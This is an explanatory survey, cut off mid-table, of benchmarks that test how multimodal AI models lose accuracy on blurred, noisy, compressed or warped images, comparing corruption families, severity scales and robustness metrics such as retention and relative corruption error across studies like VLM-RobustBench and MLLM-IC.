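# Which multimodal tasks and model families degrade most under corrupted images

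## What is tested when a multimodal model is shown a corrupted image?

A multimodal model, such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3-VL, is an AI system that takes an image and a text, usually a question, and answers in text. Developers mostly report how well these models answer questions about clear, well-framed pictures, but pictures from phones, scanners and vehicles are often blurred, dark, grainy or heavily compressed. Researchers call this kind of accidental change a corruption. Since 2023 they have built benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) to measure how much corruption lowers the share of correct answers.

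A corruption is the same operation whichever model receives the image. The term therefore excludes deliberate attacks, in which an attacker searches for a change to the pixels that makes a particular model fail. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) makes this distinction between studying common corruptions and studying worst-case perturbations.

In the basic experiment, the tester asks the model a question about an unaltered picture and records whether the answer is right. The tester then corrupts the picture and asks the same question with the same answer options. Clean accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on the unaltered pictures. The drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the corrupted pictures, in percentage points. Other measures do not always agree with the drop.

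### From image to answer

Most current multimodal models process a picture in five steps. Software first resizes the picture to dimensions the model accepts, then cuts it into small squares called patches. For instance, a picture of 336 by 336 pixels divides into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A neural network called the vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, lists of numbers that describe their content. A smaller network, the connector, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted vectors and the question as input and generates the answer.

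Corruption is applied before any of these steps. *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a study of whether benchmarks really require vision, alters the pixels before the model's standard preprocessing, as does any benchmark that supplies altered image files. The effect on later steps depends on the corruption. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so thin strokes and small objects merge into their surroundings and the lost detail can only be inferred. If the software was going to shrink a large photograph anyway, a slight blur removes detail that the vision encoder would never have received. Noise leaves outlines in place but adds random variation to each pixel, some of which shrinking averages away. Warping keeps most of the pixel values but moves them, so the edge of an object lands in the wrong place within its patch or crosses into the next one.

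Warping may do its harm mainly at the vision encoder. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) suspect that an encoder trained on ordinary patches produces misleading vectors when a corruption rearranges the patches' content, while brightness changes and noise preserve the local layout. This is a hypothesis, and their experiments do not isolate the encoder. In *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that corruptions disturb perception in fundamentally different ways, and that earlier explanations overlooked this by blaming weak visual grounding and reliance on language.

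Two further properties of the pipeline affect what a test can detect. First, the vision encoder loses information even from a clean picture. According to *CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), features suited to recognising meaning tend to discard texture, edge detail and colour distribution. Second, models differ in how they handle image size, so two models given the same corrupted file may pass rather different pictures to their encoders. Many newer models accept varying resolutions, and *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues) uses 14,400 samples to test whether performance stays stable as the resolution changes.

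### Corruption families and severity levels

The method comes from image classification, the task of naming the object in a photograph. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which applied artificial corruptions to the photographs of ImageNet, a standard test set for classifiers, at five levels of severity. Severity is the strength setting of a corruption. ImageNet-C has four families:

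- Noise adds random grain, as a camera sensor does in poor light.
- Blur covers poor focus, movement and zoom, and also "glass blur", which displaces nearby pixels as frosted glass would.
- Weather lays fog, frost or snow over the picture.
- Digital distortion includes JPEG compression and pixelation.

*Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* applied these four families, with 19 corruption types, to multimodal models in 2025. Other benchmarks have added geometric changes (rotation, shearing), colour changes and occlusion, where a block or grid hides part of the image. Papers also group corruptions differently. Saxena and colleagues classify elastic deformation, a rubber-sheet warping, as geometric, while Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, classify it as digital. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large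 Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, group corruptions by whether they act on the whole image, on regions or on single pixels, and treat weather as a special form of occlusion. Averages for "digital corruption" may therefore not be comparable between papers.

Severity levels are even harder to compare because each team chooses its own. For motion blur, Saxena and colleagues use blurring windows of 5, 9 and 15 pixels for low, middle and high severity, while Cheng and colleagues use 5, 6 and 7. The high-severity window in the second benchmark is therefore narrower than the middle-severity window in the first. A window of fixed pixel width also degrades a small picture more than a large scan.

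Some teams base the severity levels on human perception instead. Qiu and colleagues use five levels in their benchmark MLLM-IC. Where a parameter has no natural maximum, they set the top level at the strongest setting that leaves the image recognisable to people. In *R-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the low, middle and high levels by their effect on people. At the low level, people can just notice the change. At the middle level, the change is obvious but does not affect their understanding. At the high level, it can lead people to a wrong answer, for example about the number of people in a scene, so a model's error there is not clearly the model's fault.

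A higher severity level does not always make an image harder for models. On one of the two question sets that Saxena and colleagues used, the lowest setting of glass blur lowered nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, more than most other corruptions did at their highest setting. The drop shrank at some step as severity rose in 30.2% of the combinations of model and corruption on that set, and in 56.1% on the other. They interpret these reversals as real model behaviour because the same settings always produce the same image. But most drops at low severity were one point or less, small enough for a handful of questions to reverse the order.

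### VLM-RobustBench from start to finish

Saxena and colleagues designed one of the broadest tests, which their March 2026 preprint describes in detail. They started with two existing sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench covers general perception and reasoning, and its answers mostly depend on the image. MMMU-Pro has professional-level questions from 30 subjects, each with ten options. To keep the computation manageable, they drew a 20% sample from each set, balanced by category or subject, which gave them 869 MMBench questions and 532 MMMU-Pro questions.

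The test uses 49 image operations. Forty-two have three severity levels. For example, JPEG quality is set to 80, 50 or 20, and rotation to 5, 15 or 30 degrees. The other seven are either on or off, such as converting to grey, inverting the colours or flipping the image vertically. Together these give 126 + 7 = 133 corrupted settings. A fixed random seed for each question ensures that every model receives the same corrupted copy.

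Each model then answers every question under 135 conditions, including one run with the clean picture and one with no picture. For MMBench alone, that makes 117,315 answers per model. In the main runs, the model is prompted to reply with only the letter of the correct option, and a program compares that letter with the answer key.

The run without an image shows how many questions the model can answer from wording and general knowledge. Removing the image lowered the scores of the nine models in the main comparison by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so corruption can hardly do much harm on MMMU-Pro. *Seeing without Looking* uses a black image for the same purpose, because some models do not accept a question without an image. This is not quite equivalent to removing the image, since a model can still describe or misread a black rectangle.

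The preprint covers 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. They have between 4 and 30 billion parameters. Nine form the main comparison. The other two are thinking models, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Saxena and colleagues report them separately. The version of *VLM-RobustBench* accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tests 15 models from five families, according to its abstract, including GPT-5.4-mini, a proprietary model available only through OpenAI's service. The 49 operations and 133 settings are unchanged. The sample sizes, severity settings and averages given above come from the March preprint.

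Some of the operations don't resemble the accidental corruption that cameras and networks produce, and some can change the correct answer. Mirroring an image swaps left and right, but the answer key stays the same, so a model that describes the mirrored scene accurately may be marked wrong. Central occlusion can cover the object that the question is about.

"Upsample", which caused the largest losses on MMBench, is also hard to interpret. The preprint describes it only as enlarging the image by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6 with interpolation. It doesn't specify whether the program then crops or shrinks the enlarged image, which would determine what information the model loses.

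The size of the MMMU-Pro sample is also uncertain. No whole number of correct answers out of 532 gives accuracies such as 31.5% or 40.7%, but all nine clean accuracies in the main comparison fit a total of 324. If 324 is the true number, one question moves a score by about 0.3 points, and differences of a point or so between models mean little.

### Benchmarks from 2023 to 2026

Few of the other benchmarks repeat this design exactly. The earliest of them, *ChEF* (2023), is a general evaluation framework that includes image corruption in its robustness test. In *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024) present MMCBench, which has models write captions. It scores them without an answer key, by measuring how well the caption of a corrupted image agrees with the original image or with the caption of the clean version. They acknowledge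 that a model whose captions are always poor can score well on the second comparison.

The choice of test material matters as much as the scoring. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps 849 of 4,000 candidate questions for its benchmark, Bench-C. Corruption had to change the answers of each of three small models for a question to qualify, and the selection also favoured varied content. This raised the share of charts, maps and web pages and lowered the share of coarse scene questions. Bench-C therefore separates models well, but its average drop is a poor guide to the drop on a typical user's pictures.

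Cheng and colleagues selected the corruptions but not the questions. After a pilot with six models and 100 questions, they kept five of 18 candidate corruptions, partly because these five lowered accuracy and separated the models' scores. They rejected pixelation, the most damaging candidate, because it made the characters unreadable. Hao and colleagues built MMD-Bench by corrupting the images of six existing benchmarks, in order to evaluate their own training method.

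| Date | Benchmark | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | ChEF | *ChEF* | Image and text corruptions on two question sets, ScienceQA and MMBench |
| January 2024 | MMCBench | Zhang and colleagues | 29 image corruptions, light and heavy; consistency of captions |
| October 2024 | R-Bench | Li and colleagues | 33 corruptions at three levels; multiple choice, open questions and captions |
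| April 2025 | TextVQA-C and GQA-C | *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* | 19 corruptions from ImageNet-C; text in scenes, and objects and their relations |
| October 2025 | MLLM-IC | Qiu and colleagues | 40 corruptions at five levels; 34 separate abilities |
| November 2025 | Bench-C | Sui and colleagues | 19 corruptions at five levels; 849 corruption-sensitive questions |
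| March 2026 | VLM-RobustBench | Saxena and colleagues | 49 operations in 133 settings; MMBench and MMMU-Pro |
| April 2026 | MMD-Bench | Hao and colleagues | 16 corruptions at three levels; six existing benchmarks |
| June 2026 | OCR-Robust | Cheng and colleagues | Five corruptions at three levels; 812 questions on documents, charts, tables and other text-rich images |

### Synthetic and real corruption

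Nearly all of these corruptions are synthetic, made by a program that alters a clean picture. Hao and colleagues call their 16 types "real-world" corruptions because of what the types imitate, but they too apply them to existing benchmark images. Synthetic corruption gives the tester a clean and a corrupted copy of the same picture, so a changed answer can be attributed to the corruption. Sui and colleagues apply only one corruption at a time for the same reason, and concede that mixed or natural degradation may be closer to some conditions of use.

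The largest omission is probably combinations of corruptions. A photograph taken at night may be dark, grainy and blurred by movement, and a messaging service may then compress it. The programs that corrupt test images also simplify each effect. VLM-RobustBench sets the strength of fog with a single opacity value, although real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Cheng and colleagues introduce their work with examples of documents photographed in uneven light and crumpled, faded receipts, but none of their five corruptions reproduces uneven light, and they state that they do not aim to simulate real degradation.

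A real photograph taken in the dark usually has no well-lit version to compare it with. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies where inside a model a damaged image can still be repaired, included 543 real low-light photographs but could not run its repair test on them because they had no clean versions. A substitute measurement on those photographs did not match the prediction based on synthetic corruptions, and the paper leaves open whether the real darkness or the change of procedure caused the difference.

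Li and colleagues partly avoided this problem in R-Bench. Eight of its 33 corruptions arise in the scene or the camera, including harsh light, obstacles and a shaking lens. For these, they took a good photograph first and then changed the surroundings or the camera settings. The other 25 corruptions are digital alterations.

There is little direct evidence on how well synthetic corruption matches real corruption. The supplement to *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* contains one small check. Qiu and colleagues took 4,913 sharp images from RealBlur, which pairs sharp photographs with really blurred ones, and added synthetic motion blur at the second of their five levels. They then compared the sets by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in the mean and spread of features extracted by a neural network. A lower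 FID means the sets are more similar. It was 15.9 between real and synthetic blur, 22.9 between sharp images and real blur, and 26.8 between sharp images and synthetic blur. They concluded that synthetic corruptions approximate real effects faithfully.

That conclusion goes well beyond what was checked. Synthetically blurred images were closer to really blurred ones than sharp images were, but the remaining distance of 15.9 is still about 70% of the distance between sharp and really blurred images. The comparison covers only one corruption at one severity, and no model was asked questions about the images. Two sets of images can have similar overall statistics even if a model reads a street sign correctly in one and misreads it in the other. Qiu and colleagues call the study preliminary and plan a validation set of real noisy, blurred and rainy photographs with questions attached. Finding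 out whether performance drops under synthetic corruption predict drops under real corruption would require asking the same models the same questions about a sharp photograph, a synthetically corrupted version of it and its real corrupted counterpart.

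## How is the loss measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Suppose blur takes one model from 90 correct answers in 100 to 80, and another from 50 to 45. The first model loses twice as many answers, but both lose about a tenth of what they had, and the first is still far more accurate on the blurred images. Which model counts as more robust depends on whether robustness is measured by the accuracy that remains, the loss as a share of all questions, or the loss as a share of the answers the model originally got right.

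### Drop and retention

The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on corrupted ones. It counts every lost answer equally, so it favours weak models, which have few correct answers to lose. For example, a model that guesses at random has a drop of about zero.

Retention expresses the result as a share of the model's own starting point:

retention = accuracy on corrupted images ÷ clean accuracy

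Retention makes strong and weak models easier to compare, but a weak model can still rank first. Cheng and colleagues tested 18 systems on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. The highest average retention, 0.982, came from a pipeline in which PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 extracts the text and GPT-5.1 answers from that text alone. This pipeline answered only 26.4% of the questions correctly on clean images.

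They also cap each retention at 1 before averaging over the 15 corrupted conditions, so a corruption that raises accuracy cannot offset one that lowers it. For example, retentions of 1.10 and 0.90 average 1.00 without the cap and 0.95 with it. A model whose accuracy merely fluctuates will therefore appear to lose a little. They seem to have left the cap out of their confidence intervals, since the interval for Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode extends to 1.027 on documents and other everyday text, and a capped average cannot exceed 1.

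An average can hide one disastrous corruption, so Cheng and colleagues also report the worst case:

worst-case retention = lowest accuracy under any tested corruption ÷ clean accuracy

On charts, tables and geometry, Qwen3-VL-32B retains 0.928 of its accuracy on average but only 0.640 in the worst condition. The worst-case figure is less certain because it depends on a single condition. For InternVL3.5-8B on the same images, the 95% interval is 0.847 to 0.937 for average retention and 0.535 to 0.717 for worst-case retention, which is about twice as wide. Worst-case retention also tends to fall as a benchmark adds conditions, so a minimum over 15 conditions is not comparable with a minimum over the 133 settings of VLM-RobustBench.

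Saxena and colleagues count severe failures, meaning settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. The threshold in points therefore depends on the model's clean accuracy on each benchmark. For Gemma 3 12B, a drop counts as severe above 8.5 points on MMBench and above 3.3 points on MMMU-Pro. The model's severe failure rate is higher on MMMU-Pro (27.1%) than on MMBench (8.3%), although its largest single drop is smaller on MMMU-Pro (9.9 points) than on MMBench (32.1 points).

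### Accuracy above chance

Part of any multiple-choice score comes from luck. With four options, random guessing gets about 25% right, and no corruption can take that away. *ChEF* therefore subtracted the chance level before computing retention:

share kept above chance = (accuracy on corrupted inputs − chance level) ÷ (clean accuracy − chance level)

Subtracting chance accuracy mattered a great deal for the models of 2023. In *ChEF*'s tests, LLaVA, an early open-weight model, scored 43.1% on MMBench, only about 15.5 points above the 27.6% expected from guessing. If corruption had lowered its score by five points, LLaVA would have kept 88% of its total accuracy but only 68% of its accuracy above chance. InstructBLIP, the strongest of the nine models on MMBench at 65.7%, would have kept 87% of its accuracy above chance after the same loss.

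*ChEF* concluded that most of the nine models struggled with robustness, but its test did not isolate the effect of image corruption. For each question, the test applied several image corruptions in succession at random strengths and also altered the question with typing errors, paraphrases or reordered options, so either change could have caused a model to miss a question it had previously answered correctly.

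The formula also gives misleading values near the chance level. Kosmos-2 scored 34.6% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, where guessing would score 35.8%. This makes the denominator negative, so any further loss of accuracy would produce a value above 1, as if the model had improved.

### Visual gain and relative corruption error

Chance is often too low a baseline. On MMMU-Pro, guessing would score about 10%, yet InternVL3.5-8B scores 26.8% with no image at all. Saxena and colleagues use this no-image score as the baseline:

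visual gain = clean accuracy − accuracy without the image

relative corruption error = drop ÷ visual gain × 100%

A relative corruption error of 100% means the model does no better with the corrupted image than with no image. A model scores well if it keeps most of the improvement it got from seeing the clean image, regardless of its overall accuracy.

Dividing by the visual gain makes the same drop look much larger on some question sets than on others. A five-point drop is 11% of the average visual gain on MMBench and 42% on MMMU-Pro. A small visual gain also magnifies measurement noise. Saxena and colleagues report two settings with errors above 100%, both for Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, and call these corruptions "truly adversarial". In each setting, the model lost 7.4 points against a visual gain of 7.1. If the sample had 324 questions, that 0.3-point difference is one question.

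The no-image run can also distort the result. If a model tends to refuse to answer when it gets no image, its no-image accuracy falls and its visual gain rises. Its relative corruption error then improves even though it handles corrupted images the same way as before.

### Measures that include clean accuracy

The mean corruption error comes from ImageNet-C and compares each model with a fixed reference model. For one corruption type, the tester adds up the model's error rates at all severity levels and divides by the same sum for the reference:

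corruption error = sum of the model's error rates ÷ sum of the reference model's error rates × 100%

The mean corruption error is the average over all corruption types, and lower is better. Saxena and colleagues used the model with the lowest clean accuracy as the reference, which is Gemma 3 12B on MMBench and Molmo2-8B on MMMU-Pro. The formula counts all of a model's wrong answers, including those it would have gotten wrong without the corruption. An accurate model can therefore score well even if corruption harms it more than it harms other models.

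Cheng and colleagues combine three quantities in their Corruption Robustness Index, with clean accuracy written as a fraction:

index = cube root of (clean accuracy × average retention × worst-case retention)

The index is a geometric mean, chosen so that high clean accuracy could not mask poor robustness. It achieves this only in part. Clean accuracy cancels with the denominator of worst-case retention, which leaves average retention times the lowest accuracy under any corruption inside the root. The index therefore depends heavily on how many questions a model still answers correctly under the corruption that hurts it most.

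Two models tested on the charts, tables and geometry diagrams illustrate this. GPT-5.1 has higher average retention than Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (0.931 against 0.892) and higher worst-case retention (0.762 against 0.624), but a lower index (0.706 against 0.758). In its worst condition, GPT-5.1 answers 37.9% of the questions correctly, and the Qwen model 48.8%. Someone choosing between the two for damaged charts might reasonably prefer the Qwen model, even though corruption harms it more.

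### How one model can rank third and eighth

On MMMU-Pro, InternVL3.5-8B is third best of the nine models in the main comparison by mean corruption error, with 89.1%. By relative corruption error it is eighth, with 16.5%. Both figures describe the same answers, and the published averages are enough to connect them:

1. The model's clean accuracy is 41.0% and its visual gain is 14.2 points.
2. On average it loses 16.5% of that gain, which is 2.3 points.
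3. Its average accuracy on corrupted images is therefore 38.7%, and its error rate 61.3%.
4. The reference model, Molmo2-8B, has a clean accuracy of only 31.2% but loses less than 0.1 points. Its error rate on corrupted images is 68.9%.
5. Dividing 61.3 by 68.9 gives 89%, in line with the published mean corruption error.

| On MMMU-Pro | InternVL3.5-8B | Molmo2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 41.0% | 31.2% |
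| Accuracy without the image | 26.8% | 23.8% |
| Average accuracy on corrupted images | 38.7% | 31.1% |
| Average drop | 2.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Retention, without a cap | 94% | 99.8% |
| Share kept above chance | 92% | 99.7% |
| Relative corruption error | 16.5% (eighth) | 1.0% (second) |
| Mean corruption error | 89.1% (third) | 100% (joint seventh) |

Saxena and colleagues published the clean accuracies and the two corruption errors. The other rows are calculated from these figures, using a chance level of 10%.

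InternVL3.5-8B ranks well on mean corruption error almost entirely because it is accurate on clean images. Its score would have been about 86% even if its accuracy had not fallen on corrupted images. The actual fall adds only about three points to that score, though it puts the model eighth on the other measure. Molmo2-8B barely changes when the images are corrupted, but it answers fewer questions correctly.

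Small differences between neighbouring ranks deserve little weight. Qwen3-VL-30B is just ahead of InternVL3.5-8B on both measures, with a mean corruption error of 89.0% and a relative corruption error of 12.1%. Their average drops differ by about 0.3 points, which is again roughly one question. The rest of the gap in relative corruption error comes from Qwen's larger visual gain.

The averages also weight the operations differently. The on/off operations account for 7 of the 133 settings in the average relative corruption error, but 7 of the 49 types in the mean corruption error. A benchmark's choice of operations also affects the weighting in every average. In VLM-RobustBench, ten of the 49 types change colour or tone, and only two, JPEG compression and pixelation, count as digital.

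Saxena and colleagues explain the conflict between the two measures differently, writing that the InternVL3.5 models do better on relative corruption error and worse on mean corruption error. Their MMMU-Pro results show the opposite for all three InternVL3.5 models. On MMBench, the three rank sixth, eighth and ninth of nine by relative corruption error.

### Why "high severity" does not mean the same thing twice

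All these measures average over severity levels or take the worst one, but the levels have no common scale, even within one benchmark. In VLM-RobustBench, JPEG compression at quality 20 and enlargement by a factor of six are both "high" severity. On MMBench, the first lowers the Qwen3-VL models' scores by 0.3 points on average and the second by 28.7. VLM-RobustBench orders the three settings within each corruption, but it does not establish that the top settings of different corruptions change a picture equally.

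This weakens one of their main claims, that visual severity predicts difficulty poorly. Comparing a "low" glass blur with a "high" JPEG setting cannot support the claim, because the labels belong to separate scales. Comparisons between levels of the same corruption can support it, and for these they report an average rank correlation between severity and drop of 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, where 1 would mean that the drop always grows with severity.

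Cheng and colleagues addressed the problem in their pilot study by using LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares two images through features that a neural network extracts and is meant to follow human judgements of similarity. For each of the 18 candidate corruptions, a program searched for the parameter values that put the corrupted image at LPIPS distances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 from the original. The six models then answered the 100 pilot questions at each level.

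Large differences between corruptions remained after this matching. Averaged over models and levels, the loss was 46% of clean accuracy for pixelation, 45% for glass blur, 31% for elastic deformation and 12% for Gaussian noise. It was about 4% each for contrast reduction and fog, and 2% for frost. Unequal severity labels therefore cannot fully explain why some corruptions do far more harm than others, at least for reading text.

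The matching depends on LPIPS, which was not designed to measure whether a person can still read a word. Fog over a whole page may produce the same LPIPS distance as a blur that merges the letters, even though the foggy page stays legible. The losses also did not grow steadily after matching. For glass blur, accuracy rose at a third of the steps from one level to the next, though with 100 questions, one or two changed answers can produce such a rise.

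The OCR-Robust pilot matched corruptions to LPIPS targets, but the final benchmark uses three fixed settings per corruption, which Cheng and colleagues describe as approximating those targets. The final benchmark's results for glass blur and snow are therefore less comparable with each other than the pilot's.

### When corruption raises accuracy

Models sometimes answer more questions correctly with corrupted images than with the originals. *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents Bench-C, credits Xing and colleagues with identifying a "visual quality paradox", in which moderate degradation can unexpectedly improve accuracy on reasoning tasks. If the effect is real, a measure that caps retention at 1 discards evidence of it. Even if the gains are noise, an uncapped average is fairer because lucky and unlucky changes cancel out.

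Most of the accuracy gains in VLM-RobustBench are tiny. Averaged over the nine models, slight changes in brightness and light Gaussian noise raise accuracy on MMBench by 0.1 to 0.2 points, or one or two questions out of 869. A few mild colour, blur and noise settings have similar effects on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues report that all these gains are below half a point and draw no strong conclusion from them. They mention noise, a mild regularising effect and peculiarities of the question sets as possible causes.

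Clean scores vary by more than that. Cheng and colleagues report two clean accuracies for GPT-5.1 on the same 482 questions, 60.58% in their main results and 61.62% in a side experiment on combined corruptions. The two scores differ by five questions.

The most striking case is Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro. Its average relative corruption error is −6.8%, and its accuracy rises in 99 of 133 settings (74.4%). However, the average gain is only about 0.5 points, and the 99 gains are not independent, because every setting is compared with the same clean run. If that run happened to miss two borderline questions that the model usually gets right, almost every mild corruption would appear to help.

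The individual answers fit this explanation. Saxena and colleagues count how many answers change from right to wrong and how many change from wrong to right, and the drop in accuracy is the first count minus the second. For Qwen3-VL-4B, an average of 2.4% of answers turn wrong and about 2.8% turn right, or about eight and nine answers in a sample of 324 questions, so accuracy rises slightly. When the researchers prompt the same model to reason step by step, corruption instead lowers its accuracy by an average of 1.3 points.

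They interpret the negative error as confirmation that the model relies very little on the image. Weak reliance can explain why corruption does so little harm, but not why it would improve the score. A model that ignored the image would score the same with or without corruption, and Qwen3-VL-4B does use the image, since removing it lowers the score by 7.1 points. Corruption might still help on particular questions, for example by hiding a misleading detail, but the averages are not enough to tell whether this happens.

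Accuracy can also rise while the answers become less reliable in another respect. Sui and colleagues examine the probability that a model assigns to each option. Their calibration error for a question is the gap between the model's confidence in its chosen answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that stays correct while its confidence falls from 90% to 60% keeps its accuracy, but its calibration error grows from 0.1 to 0.4. Their Robustness Alignment Score starts from the change in this error:

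score = −(increase in calibration error) − overconfidence penalty − hesitation penalty

The overconfidence penalty applies when the model becomes more certain but worse calibrated, and the hesitation penalty applies when it becomes less certain but better calibrated. Each penalty is the change in certainty multiplied by the change in calibration. Computing the score requires the probability of every option, which a proprietary service may not reveal.

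Sui and colleagues found that corruption lowered average accuracy and increased uncertainty and calibration error in all 13 models they tested. Where subtle corruption raised accuracy slightly, they report that the predictions as a whole still deteriorated. Their averages give more weight to questions whose answers change often under corruption, so the figures reflect unstable questions more than typical ones.

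The gains in VLM-RobustBench are most likely due to chance, though a real effect could still exist in other tests. To show one, a tester would need to find a corruption that seems to help a model on one set of questions, then show that it also helps the same model on a new set.

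## Do counting and fine detail fail before the general scene?

A multimodal model shown increasingly corrupted images would plausibly lose counts, small parts and exact identities before it loses the general scene. Similarly, someone who takes off their glasses can usually still tell a beach from an office, but may not be able to count the boats or recognise a face.

The expectation is reasonable because several kinds of corruption damage fine detail more than large regions. Mathematically, a picture is a sum of light and dark patterns, some alternating slowly across the frame and others rapidly. The slow patterns, or low spatial frequencies, carry large regions such as sky above water. The rapid ones, or high spatial frequencies, carry edges, textures and small objects. Blur, shrinking and JPEG compression mainly remove high frequencies. Random noise affects all frequencies, but it obscures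 fine detail first because ordinary photographs have much less contrast at high frequencies.

Not every corruption removes fine detail. Turning a picture upside down or inverting its colours removes none, and warping mostly moves detail around. The detail needed for counting also depends on the size of the objects. Coarse content is enough to count two elephants that fill the frame, but counting a flock of 250 birds requires fine detail.

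Published results only partly support the expectation that counting and fine detail fail before the general scene. Models still recognize coarse content after a severe loss of detail, but the tasks that need the finest detail do not always degrade most, and there is too little evidence on counting to rank it.

### Scores by ability in MLLM-IC

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* gives the most detailed breakdown by ability. Its benchmark, MLLM-IC, has roughly 20,000 questions covering 34 narrow abilities, grouped under five broader ones. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered a smaller version, the mini set, which has 1,700 questions, 50 for each narrow ability.

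| Ability | What the questions ask about | Average accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Global context | Overall atmosphere or layout of the scene | 69.4% |
| Instances and parts | Individual objects and their components | 61.8% |
| Logical reasoning | Deductions, predictions and comparisons from the picture | 61.6% |
| Knowledge reasoning | Conclusions that need outside knowledge | 53.6% |
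| Spatial perception | Position, orientation and arrangement of objects | 53.0% |

All 11 models scored highest on global context, as expected, but these scores measure accuracy on corrupted images, not the drop from clean ones. The supplement to *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* gives clean accuracy only for the mini set as a whole, where the average is 65.0% on clean images and 60.1% on corrupted ones. Models do better on global context with corrupted images than on all abilities together with clean ones, so the global questions were probably easier even without corruption. The table could look the same if corruption had lowered accuracy on every ability by the same five points.

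The supplement does measure a change for one model, DeepSeek-VL, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. It compares accuracy at the mildest and strongest of the five severity levels. Under blur, accuracy fell by 0.25 for recognising instances and parts and by 0.17 for spatial perception. The supplement describes these numbers as percentage drops, so they probably mean 25% and 17% of the accuracy at the mildest level. They don't include any accuracy already lost at that level.

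This fits the idea that blur makes objects hard to identify before it makes them hard to locate, since a blurred object stays roughly where it was. It also shows that low accuracy doesn't always mean a large drop. Spatial perception has the lowest average accuracy of the five abilities across the 11 models, yet in DeepSeek-VL it lost less to blur than object recognition did. The comparison covers only one model and does not include global context, so it cannot show that recognition of the general scene lasts longest.

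The averages by corruption type give somewhat broader support:

- Blur lowered the 11-model average by 9.9 points, compression by 8.8, changes to texture by 8.3 and noise by 7.0.
- Colour changes lowered it by 1.8 points, and geometric changes applied to the whole picture by 1.1.

In MLLM-IC, corruptions that remove or overwrite fine detail did several times as much harm as those that recolour or move the whole picture. In VLM-RobustBench, by contrast, strong JPEG compression lowered the MMBench scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by less than a point, while strong elastic warping lowered them by about 25 points. Severity may explain part of this difference, because the strongest settings in MLLM-IC go up to the limit of what people can recognise.

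In later work, Qiu and colleagues instead divide errors into those caused by a bias towards shape and those caused by a bias towards texture. A picture can keep its outlines and lose its texture, or the reverse, so a single scale from coarse to fine may not account for all the errors.

### Image style loses most on MMBench

For individual question categories, Saxena and colleagues publish actual drops, though only for the five MMBench categories that lose most. The figures are averages over models and corruptions:

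- image style: 5.30 points
- comparing attributes of objects: 5.26 points
- understanding structured images with text: 4.81 points
- social relations between people: 4.57 points
- relations in nature: 4.51 points

The average drop across all MMBench questions is about 2.5 points, calculated from the published corruption errors and visual gains. The five categories therefore drop by roughly twice the average.

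Structured images with text include charts and diagrams, which the next section covers. Image style is a surprising category to find on this list, because telling a photograph from a painting or a sketch is a coarse judgement about the whole picture. If tasks simply degraded in order from fine to coarse, it would be near the bottom. MMBench also has categories for recognising celebrities and locating objects, which seem to depend more on detail, but neither is among the five, so each lost less than 4.51 points. The category for recognising the type of scene is also absent, as expected.

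Part of the loss on style questions may arise because the answer key stays the same when the image changes, as with mirrored images. A photograph reduced to a few tones can look like a print, but the key still labels it a photograph. Questions that compare the colours of two objects may have the same problem when the corruption changes those colours. The category averages combine all corruptions, so they can't be used to work out how much of the 5.30 points comes from this problem.

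The ranking is also unreliable. MMBench divides its questions among 20 abilities, so a sample of 869 leaves about 43 per ability. Testing nine models in 133 settings does not remove the sampling error, because every run uses the same questions. The difference between 5.30 and 5.26 points is too small to be meaningful, and another sample might well reorder all five.

Saxena and colleagues' results for single corruptions allow a more direct test. Their strongest downsampling setting, a scale of 0.15, removes almost all high-frequency content and would leave a picture 600 pixels wide with only 90 pixels' worth of detail across. Yet the average loss on MMBench was only about 7.4 points, or 16% of what the models gained from having the image. Most of the questions that the image helped models answer evidently required only its coarse content.

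Vertical flipping and colour inversion leave every edge and texture sharp, yet they lower scores more, by 10.3 and 10.1 points on average. The fixed answer key probably accounts for some of that loss, but missing fine detail is clearly not the only thing that makes a picture hard for these models. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models have learned strong expectations about which way up things are.

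### Fine visual differences in MMD-Bench

MMD-Bench addresses the question by comparing whole benchmarks. Hao and colleagues averaged the scores at each severity level over their 16 corruptions. They give both clean and corrupted scores on each benchmark only for their own model, CLEAR-RL. This 7-billion-parameter model can generate a cleaner internal version of a damaged image before it answers.

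| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Clean | Strongest level | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
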